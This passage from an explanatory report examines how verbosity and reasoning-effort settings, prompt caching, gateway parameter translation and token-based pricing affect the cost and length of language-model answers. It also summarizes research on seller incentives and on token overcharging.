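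The saving is large enough to be convincing, but the gain in accuracy is not. The percentages are consistent with three runs on each of the 14 tickets, with 38 of 42 answers correct for the new setup and 33 for the old one. A few unusual tickets could account for that difference.

### Shorter prompts

OpenAI reports that leaner system prompts improved scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal tests of coding agents, while reducing total tokens by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. It describes these ranges as directional, warns that results will vary, and tells developers to check the changes on their own tasks.

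The result doesn't show that the agents wrote shorter answers, because total tokens include the prompt, which an agent receives again on every call. Cutting 3,000 tokens from the prompt of an agent that makes 40 calls saves 120,000 input tokens even if its output stays the same. OpenAI also doesn't say how many runs it sampled or which instructions it removed, so a developer can't tell whether length instructions mattered.

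OpenAI recommends starting with a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerunning the same tests each time. Developers should keep style guidance that expresses a real requirement or corrects a fault they have measured. The ticket classifier's prompt has to keep the three permitted labels, but an old line asking for a professional tone could probably go, since no customer reads the output.

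### Changing effort during a conversation

On many models, using low effort for routine turns and high effort for difficult ones can cost more than it saves, because changing the effort level can make caching fail. Anthropic explains that stating the default level explicitly is safe because it has the same effect as leaving the setting out.

Suppose a help-window conversation on Opus 5.5 has reached 50,000 tokens. Reading it from the cache costs 1 cent. If changing the effort level invalidates the cache, processing and storing the conversation again at 1.25 times the normal input price costs 25 cents. The extra 24 cents would pay for 12,000 output tokens, far more than lower effort could save on a short reply about opening hours.

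Attaching the new level to a later message keeps the cache. OpenAI does this with an item called `configuration_update`, which applies until another replaces it. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the company's version as a beta feature that not every platform supports.

Developers without access to this feature can ask for less reasoning in the latest message, with words such as "Answer directly without deliberating." Anthropic says this doesn't reliably work on Claude Haiku 5.5 or Fable 5.2. As an alternative, Martin suggests changing effort when the program is about to summarize a long conversation, because summarizing breaks most of the cache anyway.

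On GPT-6.2, OpenAI drops the model's stored reasoning after some edits to earlier parts of a conversation, so the model may use more tokens to repeat work it has already done. A program that rewrites old messages to save input tokens could therefore use more of the expensive output tokens.

### Translating settings between companies

Many developers reach models through a gateway, a service that accepts requests in one format and passes them to several companies. Because the companies' settings differ, a gateway has to translate a setting, drop it or reject the request.

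According to OpenRouter's *Parameters*, OpenRouter translates the verbosity setting into Anthropic's effort setting for Claude models, so lowering verbosity to get a shorter answer may mainly reduce reasoning.

This could reverse what a developer intended. According to an earlier version of OpenRouter's *Claude 4.6 Migration Guide*, the service ignored the reasoning effort setting on Claude 4.6 and used verbosity to set Anthropic's effort. Since 22 June 2026, OpenRouter has translated either setting into Anthropic's effort, but it uses verbosity if a request contains both. If the program that compares two charges with the refund policy asked for high effort and low verbosity, Claude would therefore run at low effort. It would reason less than the developer asked for, and its reply might be no shorter.

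Gateways also differ in how they handle effort levels that a model doesn't support. On Inference.net, a request for "minimal" effort on a Claude model runs at low, while "none" on Opus 5.5 runs at the model's default of medium, according to the gateway's documentation page *Reasoning*. A developer who requests "none" can therefore get more reasoning than one who requests "minimal". Another gateway, NanoGPT, rejects "none" in its per-message updates for Claude Fable 5.1, according to its page *Change Reasoning Effort Within a Conversation*.

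Translation tables can be wrong or out of date. Inference.net lists "none" as a supported level for GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI says the model doesn't support it. Older models such as GPT-4o accept an effort setting through the gateway but ignore it without returning an error.

LiteLLM, a software library that connects programs to many models, raises an error by default when a model doesn't support a setting, as LiteLLM's *Drop Unsupported Params* explains. Developers can instead turn on an option called `drop_params`, which removes the setting and sends the rest of the request. An error stops the program but alerts the developer at once. If LiteLLM drops a verbosity setting, the help window keeps working, but its answers return to the new model's default length, and the developer may not notice until the bill arrives.

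Moving a conversation between companies also loses the cache. Sending each turn to the cheapest available model may therefore mean paying full price to process the whole conversation again, which could cancel the saving on output.

### Who chooses the length?

In the help window, the support company chooses the settings and pays for the tokens, while its customers read the answers. The company saves money on every sentence it removes. Customers who don't understand an answer will ask again or call, but the cost of helping them appears in the staffing budget, not on the model company's invoice. A developer who judges the settings only by the invoice will tend to make answers too short.

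People who use Claude in Anthropic's own apps can make some of this choice themselves by setting the effort level. Anthropic tells them that lower effort makes their usage allowance last longer, so someone who chooses more reasoning has less of that allowance left for later.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides don't give the share of API requests that set verbosity or effort, so it's unclear how often developers choose a level rather than accept the default. OpenAI says that teams can overlook such features because they are partly outside the prompt. Most Claude Code users kept medium effort when it was the default, but people using a coding tool may behave differently from developers who write a request once and send it many times. A few large customers could also account for most of the requests that set a level.

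If many developers accept the defaults, the model company decides how many tokens they buy. It also decides how much reasoning a level such as medium produces, even for developers who choose that level explicitly.

### What does the seller gain from longer answers?

A company that charges by the token can profit from computation that isn't worth its cost to the customer. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an invented example. A provider can run its model with little or much computation, and it charges 25% more than its costs. The customer values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents.

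| | Accuracy | Provider's cost | Price | Customer's gain | Provider's profit | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little computation | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| Much computation | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |

The only rival offers the customer a gain of about 38 cents at best, so the customer stays with this provider either way. The provider therefore chooses more computation, which quadruples its profit but reduces the total gain. A rival that offered the customer 60 cents would force the provider back to the option with less computation.

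Artola Velasco and colleagues found in experiments with open models that such a market could be up to 19% inefficient. They propose an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected quality for each job, and the winner's payment depends on how much more value it offers than the runner-up. This would reward providers for useful answers instead of long ones, but someone would have to measure quality reliably.

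In their model, the provider chooses the amount of computation. A developer who sets the effort level makes part of that choice, so the model better fits requests that omit the setting.

A fixed price per request can lead a seller that pays for the computation to generate too little. In *Who Pays for Thinking?*, Feng and Stiller (2026) compare fixed pricing with charging for hidden tokens. They measured quality, time and computing costs on 106 programming tasks, and increased computation by generating more candidate answers before returning one. For the three models with known prices, customers' bills rose faster than the cost of computation in every configuration, which gives a seller that charges by the token a reason to generate more.

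Feng and Stiller calculate how much a correct answer must be worth to justify the extra computation:

v = (d × change in wrong answers + w × change in waiting time + change in computing cost) / change in correct answers,

where d is the harm from a wrong answer and w is the cost of waiting one second. Suppose more computation raises the share of correct answers by five percentage points, leaves the share of wrong ones unchanged because the model gives up less often, and adds 4 cents of computing cost and 1 cent of waiting. The extra computation is worthwhile if a correct answer is worth more than 5 cents / 0.05 = $1. At 40 cents, charging by the token could lead to too much computation, and at $3, a fixed price could lead to too little.

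OpenAI and Anthropic charge by the token for their APIs and by subscription for their chat products. In October 2026, an update made GPT-6 more concise in ChatGPT for people on the free and cheapest plans. This fits the incentive to shorten answers for users who don't pay for each additional token, but it could equally be a response to readers who dislike long answers.

Limited computing capacity weakens a company's incentive to lengthen API answers. Unnecessary tokens bring in extra money at little cost when chips are idle, but when every chip is busy, they replace tokens the company could have sold to another customer at the same price. A shortage alone therefore makes neither longer nor shorter API answers more profitable. It does give the company a strong reason to shorten answers for subscribers, which frees capacity for customers who pay by the token.

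Dishonest providers could also inflate a bill by secretly lengthening a model's output. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested five methods of doing this and found that all five substantially increased billable tokens while largely preserving the usefulness of the answers. To detect such tampering, the researchers propose that the customer add a similar push for longer answers. If the output grows less than expected, someone may have lengthened it already.

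A provider could also misreport how many tokens a text contains, because the same word can be divided into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) recommends charging by the character, which would remove the gain from miscounting, though providers would still earn more from longer answers. Both studies show that such overcharging is possible, but not that any company does it.

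Competition seems to restrain the major sellers, judging by their public conduct. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as costing less per task than earlier models despite a higher price per token. Anthropic has released a tool that looks for savings in customers' programs, and Martin reports that it cut costs by 24% to 73% on four public tests. Anthropic may expect to earn the money back if customers give cheaper models more work.

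The smallest of those savings, 24% on a coding test, was the only one that came partly from asking for shorter text. The tool set effort to medium and limited the agent's output to a few concise sentences. Since medium is the default on Opus 5.5, the original setup presumably used a higher level, and a developer using the default would save less. The larger savings came mostly from caching, batch processing, smaller documents and, in one case, lower effort.
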